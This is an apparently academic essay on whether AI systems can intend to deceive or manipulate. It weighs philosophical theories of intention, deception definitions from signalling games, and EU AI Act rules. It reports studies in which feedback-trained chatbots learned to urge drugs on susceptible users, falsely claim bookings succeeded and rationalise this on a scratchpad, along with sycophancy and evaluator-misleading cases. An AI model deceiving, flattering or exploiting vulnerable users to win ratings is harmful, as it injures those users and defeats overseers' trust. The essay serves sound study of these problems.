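When we take what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way really does have those beliefs and desires, and we don't have to look inside it to find them.

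Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adopt this view largely because it is useful. A programmer who says that Gemini, Google's language model, "thinks" she is using a different tool knows what to add to her prompt. The paper also describes a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks even if no component of the program represents them, since the program may find each one separately by searching through possible moves. If we required an intention to be an inner state, we would miss a pattern that the opponent can use.

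The usual objection is that the view ascribes beliefs and desires to too many systems. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is 18. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that Dennett avoids this result by requiring the ascription to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. For a thermostat, "it switches on below 20 degrees" explains the behaviour at least as well as the ascription does, and better if someone swaps the heater for a cooler.

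This condition also excludes the network with random weights that shows everyone addictive clips, since we can predict everything it does from the rule "it always shows addictive clips". But for the same reason it rules out a recommender that learned this policy from millions of hours of viewing. The intentional stance becomes useful only when a system varies its means, for example by sending football clips to one user and diet clips to another, and switching to something else when either stops working.

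A lookup table is a harder case. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. We could predict its replies by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, yet it only looks them up. Smith and colleagues point out that some of the replies might look like strategic deception to an observer, but that no detector could find them by examining the table, because the stored lies would have nothing in common.

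A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could build such a table, because there are too many possible conversations to store. This reply works for chatbots but not for simple recommenders. If a recommender considers only the last three clips a user watched, from a catalogue of a thousand, the table needs a billion rows and would fit on a laptop. An engineer could fill the table with the trained network's choices and replace the network with it, and no user would notice. Dennett would have to say that the table has the same intentions as the network. Anyone who finds this absurd believes that a system's intentions depend partly on how it arrives at its choices.

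The stance may also be too imprecise for the causal definitions, in which a verdict can depend on whether "up late watching" is one variable or two. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says he left his keycard at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket. They doubt that there is always a fact about which of these he believes, since many ascriptions would predict the same behaviour.

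The stance has led to different verdicts on language models. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires according to every viable theory of this general kind. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), are less sure. They are impressed by coding agents that divide a task into parts, test their code and try again when something fails. But these agents get their goals from the user's prompt and usually start each session without memories of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière's argument that alignment training produces only shallow habits that depend on the prompt.

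The point about prompts seems the weakest of these, because an accountant gets her goals from her employer and still intends to finish the accounts.

### A state that stands for the outcome

Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended representational theories, on which a belief is an inner state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behaviour. An intention would then be an inner state that represents an outcome and guides the system towards it. On this view, the copied table lacks such a state. The view also implies that two recommenders could send every user the same clips even though only one of them intended anything.

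These theories have to say what makes a state represent something. Dretske's answer relies on learning. Suppose a bird enters a certain visual state when it sees red pellets, and learns to peck in that state because the pellets taste good. On Dretske's account, the state comes to represent red pellets, and the bird's pecking is an action. A thermostat also has a state that occurs at low temperatures and turns on the heating, but a designer set up that connection. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why the connection has to come from learning rather than evolution or design.

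Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, accepts the learning requirement but finds Dretske's conditions too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, meets them. It learned to output "panda" when in an internal state that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to do this because of that correlation. Yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. According to Butlin, this is because AlexNet's labels don't affect which picture comes next, and because its training compared each label only with the correct one.

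A system that learns from rewards can do something more. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow from action *a* in state *s*, and corrects it by

R + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

where R is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose a recommender can show a clip that holds a user for five minutes before she leaves, or a teaser that holds her for only two but makes her want a series worth 30 minutes. At first it values the teaser at 2. Once it has learned what the series is worth, with γ at 0.9, the correction is 2 + 27 − 2 = 27, and if it makes the whole correction at once, the teaser's value rises to 29. The recommender now shows the teaser because of what it leads to. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental, and concludes that reinforcement learning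 systems are agents while systems like AlexNet are not.

By this criterion, a recommender trained only to predict the next item from logs is closer to AlexNet. Its recommendations affect what users do later, but this training does not reward it for those effects. Kuaishou's recommender was trained this way in the stage that used a loss.

Butlin defines the most basic form of agency, which doesn't require plans. His agents may have no intentions about particular outcomes. The recommender's value of 29 represents how good the teaser is, but not that the user will watch a series or go to bed late. Some recent definitions of agency are stricter. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes the essential property of an agent to be the ability to model what would happen if it acted differently. A table of Q-values doesn't provide this ability. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active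 Inference*, require an agent's actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires and coherent with a model of the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue, partly on the basis of findings like those about the network that plays Othello, that language models already meet the main philosophical conditions for representing the world. They expect representational theories to be easier to apply to such models than Dennett's theory, since researchers can examine everything inside a model. But a representation of the world counts as a belief or a desire only if it also guides action in the right way, and they think the evidence on that is inconclusive.

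*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that large language models lack the intentions that give words their meaning. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes there and says so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is enough for an intention that this thought explains her answer, even if she didn't consciously plan it. They argue that a language model has no such thought because it only calculates which tokens are likely to follow others. They say it even encodes "bat" the same way whether the word means an animal or sports equipment. In their view, if the model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

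The argument about "bat" holds only at the start of the computation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a word's encoding is the same in every context at first, but each layer then updates it with information from the words before it. "Bat" will therefore produce a different internal state after a sentence about caves than after one about cricket. The claim about predicting tokens also assumes that a network aims at what its training rewarded, but the network that ran past the coin did not do this.

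Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion applies more to lying than to manipulation. A thief who walks backwards through the snow deceives people without saying anything, and a recommender system that can only show videos could do the same.

### Can a policy be committed to anything?

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that to intend something is to have settled on it, which takes more than beliefs and desires. A woman who intends to visit her sister in May stops comparing that trip with others and starts looking at trains. She will reconsider if her sister falls ill, but not every time she feels like staying at home.

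Most reinforcement learning systems instead choose an action for now, then choose again at the next step. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that models of this kind can't explain how people resist temptation. Its example is an unpleasant task that someone has to do before Friday and can put off each day, at a growing risk that something will get in the way.

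Suppose someone has a task that takes 5 units of effort, but effort counts double on the day she has to make it. Each day of delay after Monday adds risk equivalent to another 4 units. On Sunday, she sees a total burden of 5 if she does the task on Monday and 9 if she does it on Tuesday, so she decides on Monday. When Monday comes, the burden is 10 if she does it that day and still 9 if she waits until Tuesday. She will do the task on Monday if Sunday's decision stands, but if she decides again every morning, she will put it off until the last possible day.

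The abstract gives three ways reinforcement learning might explain why she does it early. Perhaps the task wasn't really a burden for her, since she chose it. Perhaps the risk of delay led her to adopt a higher-level policy for such cases. Or perhaps she rehearsed the steps and stored them as one unit. The abstract rejects all three, mainly because they treat memory as a source of information for the next choice. She instead needs a memory of having decided, which protects the decision from Monday's temptation.

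*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) defends the opposite view. It holds that planning consists of simulating the results of future decisions in a model of the environment. Someone who wants a drink chooses the drink and how to reach for it in the same process, so no prior intention ends the deliberation and starts the search for means. This may be right about how people arrive at plans, but it doesn't explain why the woman in the example keeps to hers.

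But a machine may never face her problem. Standard reinforcement learning discounts future outcomes at a constant rate, which can't produce a reversal like the one on Monday. A system that counted effort the same on every day would still compare 5 with 9 on Monday, so it would do the task without the commitment she needs.

A recommender that computes each recommendation afresh could therefore send a teenager diet clips every night for a month without having settled on doing so. Ward and colleagues say that an agent that has chosen a policy is committed to what the policy prescribes, but this isn't commitment in Bratman's sense. Unlike the woman, who could reconsider her decision but doesn't, the recommender has no decision to reconsider.

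Coding agents come closer because, as Goldstein and Levinstein note, they often write a list of steps and then follow it. The network computes each token afresh, but the list remains part of its input and affects what the agent does an hour later. A researcher could test whether the list acts as a commitment by offering the agent a tempting shortcut halfway through and, separately, telling it that the task has changed. An agent with a commitment should usually ignore the shortcut but revise the list when the task changes.

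### Acting from habit

People also do many things intentionally without having planned them, such as braking for a cyclist. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone acts intentionally if a desire, together with a belief that the action will help to satisfy it, causes the action in the right way. On this account, the person doesn't have to deliberate. Markus Schlosser likewise allows that people can act intentionally out of habit.

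This seems to support attributing intentions to model-free policies, which also act without deliberating, but it depends on the kind of habit. In 1982, the psychologist Christopher Adams reported an experiment with rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. He made the pellets unappealing by pairing them with illness, then tested the rats with a lever that no longer produced pellets. Rats with moderate training pressed it less than before, while rats with much more training pressed it about as often as before.

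The driver resembles the rats that stopped. She changes gear without thinking, but she would stop reaching for the lever if she realised the car was automatic, so her habit still depends on what she believes and wants. A Q-learning recommender resembles the rats that went on. It stores the value 29 but not what that value was for. If the series became worthless, the recommender would keep showing the teaser until new experience lowered the value, or indefinitely if its weights were fixed.

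Davidson's account requires a belief about what the action will bring about. The stored value contains no such belief, though one could call it a belief that showing the teaser is a good idea. Ashton and Franklin look for the missing belief in the agent's past, so they conclude that a model-free agent may be intentional only together with its training environment. If Davidson is right that the belief has to cause the action, a policy can act intentionally without deliberating, but it must have some representation of what its action is for.

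### The network or the character?

All these theories assume that we know whose beliefs and desires we are describing. With a language model this isn't obvious, because the same network can write as a doctor, a swindler or a helpful assistant. Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role, so that we can describe the character in everyday psychological terms without assuming that the network has the character's beliefs.

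They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A language model can say it has thought of an object without having chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The network had only a range of possible objects, even though the character it was playing had one in mind.

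Smith and colleagues had similar trouble finding clear examples of deception. In one benchmark test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and that after an incident the President is asking whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, assured him that it was. The benchmark counts this answer as dishonest. But Gemini also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always answered as Gemini again.

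They got a different result by telling Gemini, in a plausible system prompt, that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then kept saying it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to change its answer without strong counter-evidence or something close to a jailbreak. "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect, and neither did telling Gemini that it was some more far-fetched character, which suggests that it wasn't just following instructions. Smith and colleagues think the plausible prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself.

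So when Gemini says "I am Qwen", there are at least three possibilities:

| What Gemini believes | What it wants | Does it intend to deceive? |
|---|---|---|
| It is Gemini, and the user doesn't know | The user to think it is Qwen | Yes |
| It is Gemini, and the user has asked for a performance | To play the part well | No |
| It is Qwen | To answer truthfully | No |

Ward and colleagues' subjective definition gives a clear answer for each row, but doesn't determine which row is correct. Smith and colleagues note that in most situations we can reasonably guess that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure about both beliefs and desires, and in a conversation we have little evidence besides what it says. We catch a human liar when she does something that contradicts what she says, but if a chatbot contradicts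 itself, it isn't clear which statement it believes. An agent that can use tools gives us more evidence. If it told the President that all was well while ordering new locks, it would be harder to argue that it was just performing.

Even when a model appears to be trying to mislead, it may not be. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma, a smaller Google model, a multiple-choice question about viruses. They asked for a single letter and stated in the prompt that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then added that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A competent deceiver would not have disclosed this. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while still following the format, although they allow that it may have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

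An actor who plays Macbeth doesn't intend to kill anyone, because he knows that the dagger is a prop and that the audience knows it too. But suppose a company instructs a chatbot to play "Anna", a lonely woman who wants a customer to keep paying for messages. The customer believes that Anna exists, and he loses money. It would be odd to say that nobody deceived him just because the chatbot was playing a role. The chatbot's own intention depends on whether it represents him as knowing about the performance. If it represents him as fooled, and picks its words to keep him fooled, then the character's intention and the network's are hard to tell apart.

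### One intention per conversation

If a model's beliefs and goals change with the prompt, there may be no single subjective model from which to calculate what it intends. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One of the two replies they suggest is that the instability is only on the surface. The model may have a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. That would allow the model to have stable beliefs, but it assumes that the model lies, and an investigator of deception is trying to find out whether it does.

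Their other reply is more promising. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. An instance playing chess has no interest in poetry, but it wants to win, and saying so helps us predict its moves. In Ward and colleagues' terms, we would calculate expected utility separately for each context *c* and apply their definition within it.

This requires only one subjective model per context. People's desires also vary with their surroundings, though less dramatically, and we still say that a man who is ruthless at poker and generous at home has intentions in both places.

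A tester usually guarantees an outcome by adding a sentence to the prompt, which changes the context from *c* to *c*′. The comparison is fair if the sentence changes only what is certain to happen, but if it also makes the model think it is in a story or a safety test, she is comparing what two different agents would do. She would have to check that the model's other beliefs and its apparent role stayed the same, for example by asking the same unrelated questions before and after. However, Smith and colleagues point out that if the model is keeping up a lie, its answers to these questions may be part of the lie.

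Contexts can also be too short for the harm. Suppose a companion chatbot without memory talks to a man every evening, and each time persuades him to stay a little longer instead of going out. After a year he has lost touch with his friends. Each evening's agent may have intended to keep him for another half hour, but none lasted long enough to intend that he lose touch with his friends over the year.

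## How does the verdict change with where the intention is placed?

Suppose a man loses his friends because of a companion chatbot. The chatbot may intend nothing beyond the next half hour, while its training may have favoured behaviour that kept him coming back for a year. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the chatbot and still disagree about whether it manipulated him, because one looks for the intention in the conversation and the other in the training. The same problem affects deception, whose definition involves the deceiver's beliefs as well as its intentions.

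### A bluff, with numbers

Under the definition in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller doesn't believe it. The test for belief uses only behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

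In the paper's war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. Only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 units of utility if the target doesn't attack, and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The target wants to attack only weak signallers.

Suppose the signaller always defends. Seeing it defend then tells the target nothing, and since most signallers are strong, the target leaves it alone. A signaller that retreated would give itself away, and the target would attack. The bluff is therefore worth

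0.9 × (2 + 1) + 0.1 × (2 + 0) = 2.9

and the honest policy, which retreats when weak, is worth

0.9 × (2 + 1) + 0.1 × (0 + 1) = 2.8

Now guarantee that the target won't attack a weak signaller. The honest policy is then worth

0.9 × (2 + 1) + 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 3.0

which is more than the bluff. By Ward and colleagues' inequality, the signaller that always defends intends to prevent the attack when it is weak. The target, for its part, does what it would have done if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. It falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

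The third condition is that the signaller doesn't believe it is strong. A signaller that always defends meets this condition because it would do the same whichever type it had observed, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its strength. (The paper says that the signaller doesn't believe it is weak, which is also true but isn't the condition in the definition.) A network that ignores its input and always outputs "defend" also meets the condition. Nothing in the network stands for strength or weakness, yet once we supply the utilities, it counts as deceiving the target whenever it is weak.

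One could instead require the signaller to believe that the proposition is *false*, as the usual account of deception does. The paper's other game shows the difference. A signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and reports a number to a target, who bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. On those occasions a deceptive signaller reports the next number. If it sees 0, it reports 1, but it would have reported 2 if it had seen 1, so it is acting as it would only if it had seen 0. By the behavioural test, it believes the number is 0 while the target believes it is 1, so it deceives the target under the stricter definition too.

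The stricter definition clears the network that always defends, but it also clears a commander who knows that he is weak and always holds his position. The game gives him only one decision, and it doesn't reveal his belief. His belief would show if he could also send for reinforcements and did so only when weak. A network with a single output has no other decision that could reveal a belief, so someone would have to look inside the network to find one.

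There is a similar gap for intention. If the attack became impossible, the signaller would switch to honesty only if something could still change its policy. In the paper's experiments, a simple learning algorithm searches for a good policy, so such a switch is plausible during training, but a finished network that always defends would go on defending. A case can therefore meet the definition of deception when the intention is in the training and the missing belief is in the network.

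That may not matter to an engineer who only wants to avoid deceptive policies. The paper uses the definition as a filter during training, which checks a candidate policy in every possible setting and rejects it if it deceives. It is acceptable for the filter to reject a network that has no beliefs, since nobody is blaming the network. In both games, the filter led to the best honest policy. Another method, which stopped the signaller from learning to influence the target, also produced honesty in the war game, but it produced nothing useful in the number game, where influencing the target was the only way to gain anything. Checking every setting would quickly become impractical outside such small games.

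### Four systems, four places to look

Suppose we ask about the following systems:

- A model-free recommender, which learned from rewards for watch time, shows a teenager clips that produce a craving.
- A pretrained language model, which has only learned to predict text, continues a phishing email. The reader believes that the email comes from her bank.
- A tutoring program earned rewards in training when students solved the next exercise. Those students said "I understand" only when they could solve it, and the program learned to get them to say so. Real students also say it when the tutor praises a wrong answer.
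- A company's prompt tells a language model to get customers to renew their subscriptions. The model writes, "The offer has no deadline, but she'd renew if she thought it ended tonight." It then tells the customer that the offer ends tonight.

Whether each system intended the effect depends on where we look:

| System and effect | Training | Behaviour | Internal representations | Written reasoning |
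|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender: the craving | Intended | Not intended | Probably not intended | Nothing to read |
| Pretrained model: the reader's false belief | Not intended | Intended, if it imitates well enough | Depends on how it represents the writer | Nothing to read |
| Tutor: the student's "I understand" | Not intended | Intended | Unknown without tests | Nothing to read |
| Sales assistant: the customer's false belief | Not intended | Intended, if it drops the claim once she is certain to renew | Unknown without tests | Intended |

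If the intention is placed in training, the verdict on the recommender assumes that the craving was part of why training favoured the clips. Retraining without the craving could confirm this. The finished policy only looks up a clip for each viewing history. Nobody can tell it that the teenager will stay anyway, and the value it stores for a clip doesn't record what made the clip valuable. If the intention has to be in the policy, this recommender can't manipulate anyone, even if it keeps teenagers awake. That excludes too much for anyone who wants to protect them, because the craving does explain why they see these clips. But placing the intention in training also attributes one to the network that always defends, even though that network doesn't respond to anything.

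The pretrained model is the reverse case. Its loss never depended on what readers believed, so training had no intention about those beliefs. But a scammer who already has a password stops asking for it, and a model that imitates scammers well will do the same. If we add to the prompt that the reader has sent her password, the model's next email may ask for something else. The model would then pass Alice's test because it copies people who would pass it.

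A model that writes a scam email may intend to mislead, or it may only be imitating people who did. Carroll and colleagues mention evidence that language models infer and represent the mental states of the people who wrote their training text, though other researchers dispute it. If a representation of the scammer's aim determines which words the model chooses, the email misleads the reader because of that aim, and it makes little difference to her that the aim was first someone else's. If the model has only learned how such emails tend to continue, the behavioural test is too broad.

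Training rewarded the tutor for solved exercises and never for the words "I understand". But the finished tutor tries an explanation, then an easier question, then praise for a wrong answer, and stops when the student says she understands. Like the network that ran past the coin, it pursues something that merely accompanied its reward. An investigator who read only the reward function would therefore miss an aim that the policy seems to have.

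The retraining test could also mislead us about the tutor. Suppose every student in training had said "I understand" whatever the tutor did. Training might well have produced a different tutor, because the words would no longer have distinguished good lessons from bad ones. That result would show only that we had removed the correlation between those words and good lessons, from which the original tutor learned the wrong goal, and not that training produced the original tutor for the sake of the words.

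The sales assistant got its goal from the prompt. If its general training contained no renewals, guaranteeing renewals would not have changed that training. We could attribute the intention to the company, but the company asked only for renewals, and the model itself came up with the false deadline, in writing, as a way to get them.

The assistant's written reasoning is also evidence about its beliefs. The assistant would presumably say "tonight" whether or not the offer ended tonight, so the behavioural test implies that it has no belief about the deadline, just as the test implies that the bluffing signaller has no belief about its own strength. The sentence "The offer has no deadline" in that reasoning is better evidence, because it shows that the assistant had the information when it wrote the claim.

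Still, a rule that treated written reasoning as the intention would include models that write down motives they don't act on. It would also miss any model that writes nothing, so a company could avoid the verdict by turning the reasoning off. Requiring an internal representation that drives the choice avoids these errors, and of the four options it gives the best reason to say that the system itself intended something. But it clears the recommender altogether and leaves most other verdicts open until someone does the experiments.

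### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

A real experiment raises all these difficulties at once. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from users, as a company might with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. It talked to simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Each cycle of conversations and ratings ended with an update that made replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more probable and replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth less probable.

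The users made four kinds of request. Some wanted a therapist's support with a problem such as drinking or theft. Some wanted to book a flight or a restaurant, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error. Some asked whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and others asked political questions. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to take drugs and telling customers it had made bookings that didn't exist. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

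At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad replies, which isn't realistic for people who seek therapy. So Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The model's input described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage such behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. After training, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

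The model also learned to target susceptible users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variant, half the users were susceptible, and the notes distinguished them only by their preference for red over blue. The model learned to target them even faster, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it behave more cautiously. In another variant, nothing distinguished the two groups at the start, so the model could only tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

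Training certainly aimed at the ratings, since equal ratings for every reply would have left nothing to separate good examples from bad ones. Whether it also intended the harm depends on the setting, although a person who gambles after talking to the model from either setting might notice no difference between the two. In the therapy setting, the conversation ended after one reply, so the rating couldn't depend on whether the user later relapsed, and the relapse was a side effect by the retraining test. In the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and tended to rate the model's later replies more highly, so training intended their risk-taking as a means to better ratings.

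The finished model's behaviour is harder to interpret. Williams and colleagues gave it two versions of the same user, a restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction, that differed only in character traits. It told the version with a dependent character to take a small hit to get through the week, and encouraged the other to find alternatives. The traits affected the advice, but this isn't enough to establish an aim. As the experiment with colours shows, a model can learn to encourage people who like red without representing them as easy to please, or representing their approval at all.

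A test closer to Alice's would be to tell the model that this user will give a thumbs-up whatever it replies. If the model then stopped encouraging him, and a similar remark about someone else's thumbs-up made no difference, getting his approval would look like its reason for encouraging him.

The false bookings also resemble the bluff in the war game. Because the tool failed in every conversation, training never rewarded the model for distinguishing a failed booking from a successful one. The model may have learned to announce success whatever the tool returned. If so, the behavioural test implies that it has no belief about the booking, and it deceives the customer under the definition that requires only the absence of belief. Before training, the model almost always behaved properly, so it could presumably read the error message then. Running the trained model with a working tool would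 show whether its reply still depends on the message.

### A manipulator who means well

Williams and colleagues also had one of the trained therapy models reason on a hidden scratchpad before it replied. Its first explanations were vague, so they wrote a prompt with repeated questions about why it had its goals. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though it was often willing to manipulate or deceive the user for their supposed benefit. Rarely, it gave a worse motive, such as keeping control over the user's life.

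According to the notes in an extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies. In one of those 19, the model reversed the warning in its reasoning and wrote that he would die if he *didn't* take the drug.

If we took this text as a statement of the model's intention, we would usually conclude that the model meant to help. Williams and colleagues instead call it motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who come up with justifications for what they already want to do. They say the text would be evidence of an intent to manipulate if it reflected the model's real reasoning, but they draw no firm conclusion because such text may not.

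A further reason for doubt is that they trained the model without the scratchpad, so it had learned to give harmful advice before it wrote any of these justifications. Writing them also almost never changed the advice. The reply about the doctors was the only case they saw where reasoning first led the model to advise against the drug. The model's stated concern for the user therefore seems to have had little to do with what it told him.

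All these users were simulated, and the simulations had unrealistic features, such as a booking tool that never works. The 2% result makes this less of a problem, because it requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad advice. There is also some evidence from real people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers to factual and coding questions.

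A deployed system showed a milder form of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI named a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as one of the likely causes. The case shows that companies use this kind of feedback in training and that the results can surprise them. It wasn't a replication, since the update combined several changes and the flattery wasn't limited to a few susceptible users.

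### Leaving out the system's intention

If a chatbot talks a user into taking methamphetamine, a regulator might decide that the user deserves protection whatever the chatbot intended. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act mostly takes this approach. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The result must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, if the aim or the result is to distort their behaviour in a significantly harmful way. The vulnerability must come from a person's age, a disability, or her particular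 social or economic circumstances. This second ban doesn't require an impaired ability to make informed decisions.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) explain that intent is sufficient for the ban but not necessary. Any objective may belong to the company that provides the system, whoever deploys it, or the system itself. The ban also covers manipulation that no human intended, such as when a system learns manipulative techniques from its training data or learns to game human feedback. The phishing email and the therapy chatbot could therefore both fall under the ban without anyone deciding what either system intended. The guidelines aren't binding, but courts and authorities are likely to find them persuasive, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited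 AI Practices* (2025).

The Act still raises a question about purpose, because it refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The European Commission takes this to mean techniques that are designed to undermine people's free choice, or that objectively aim to. Incidental manipulation doesn't count, provided that the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. In the earlier example, the recommender learned to favour short clips because of slow connections, and happens to form habits. A court might have trouble deciding whether this is incidental, but it could at least find out what the company did once the habits became likely, since company records are easier to examine than the reasons for a network's preference.

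A ban based on effects still needs a causal model, but of the person affected. Applying the ban requires working out what that person would have decided without the technique, so the problem of choosing a reference set returns in another form. The guidelines suggest asking how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, and looking at specific individuals where the manipulation is highly personalised. Looking at individuals matters in cases like Williams and colleagues' therapy model, which gave the average user good advice.

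The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of deception. A customer who arrives at a restaurant without a reservation has a bad evening, and one who renews a subscription because of a false deadline may lose only a few euros. Both systems deceived someone in the ordinary sense, but Article 5 probably doesn't ban what they did. European consumer law may cover the false deadline, because it prohibits misleading commercial practices that are likely to affect what an average consumer buys. The Commission also wants the bans in the AI Act read narrowly, partly because they carry its highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

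The list of vulnerabilities also has gaps. It covers the teenager because of her age, and the guidelines describe a similar case, a game that uses personalised rewards to keep children playing compulsively. But people can be gullible or lonely at any age and income. Under the guidelines, loneliness falls outside Article 5(1)(b), though a system that exploits it may fall under 5(1)(a). A favourite colour doesn't fit neatly into any of the listed groups either, even if a chatbot can use it to identify exactly which victims to target.

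### Whose intention, if not the system's?

A definition can also keep intention but attribute it to people, as Hilbert does for liability and Starace and colleagues do for deceptive design. This suits criminal law, which often requires a guilty mind, and designers leave emails and test results that a court can read. But it clears everyone involved when gradient descent finds a means that nobody planned, such as the craving or the advice to take drugs.

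Carroll and colleagues discuss the philosopher Marcia Baron's account of human manipulation, which suggests a way to close part of this gap. On Baron's view, a manipulator needn't be aware of intending to manipulate. It is enough that she intends to achieve some aim and is reckless about how she achieves it. A company that sets out to raise watch time and doesn't care how the recommender does it would therefore seem to count as a manipulator, while a company that tested carefully for cravings and missed them would not.

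Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. A trading program that learned by itself to create a false impression of demand could therefore count as manipulating the market in London but not in New York. Intent can still matter where the law doesn't require it. Most American laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent, but courts still treat proof of it as important evidence.

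A court could also ask what the company should have foreseen. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether harm was reasonably likely depends partly on whether the company could reasonably have foreseen it and whether it took appropriate measures. The guidelines exclude harm from outside causes that the company couldn't have foreseen or controlled, such as depression caused by events in a user's own life. Under this standard, a company can't excuse a craving just by saying that nobody planned it, and it has a reason to test its systems before releasing them.

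The standard's weakness is that it may not protect the first victims of a new kind of manipulation, because nobody could have foreseen it. What is foreseeable also changes as researchers publish their findings. A company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings in 2020 could plausibly say it had no idea the chatbot would single out vulnerable users. That claim would be much harder to believe after Williams and colleagues' experiment.

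To judge whether a repair will last, a regulator needs to know what the harmful behaviour was for, as well as its effect and what the company should have expected. Williams and colleagues tried to repair the booking assistant by using another model to remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk customers out of making them. The training still rewarded customer satisfaction, and a customer who decides not to travel never discovers that the booking failed. If the false claims had been only a phrase copied from other text, removing them might have been enough.
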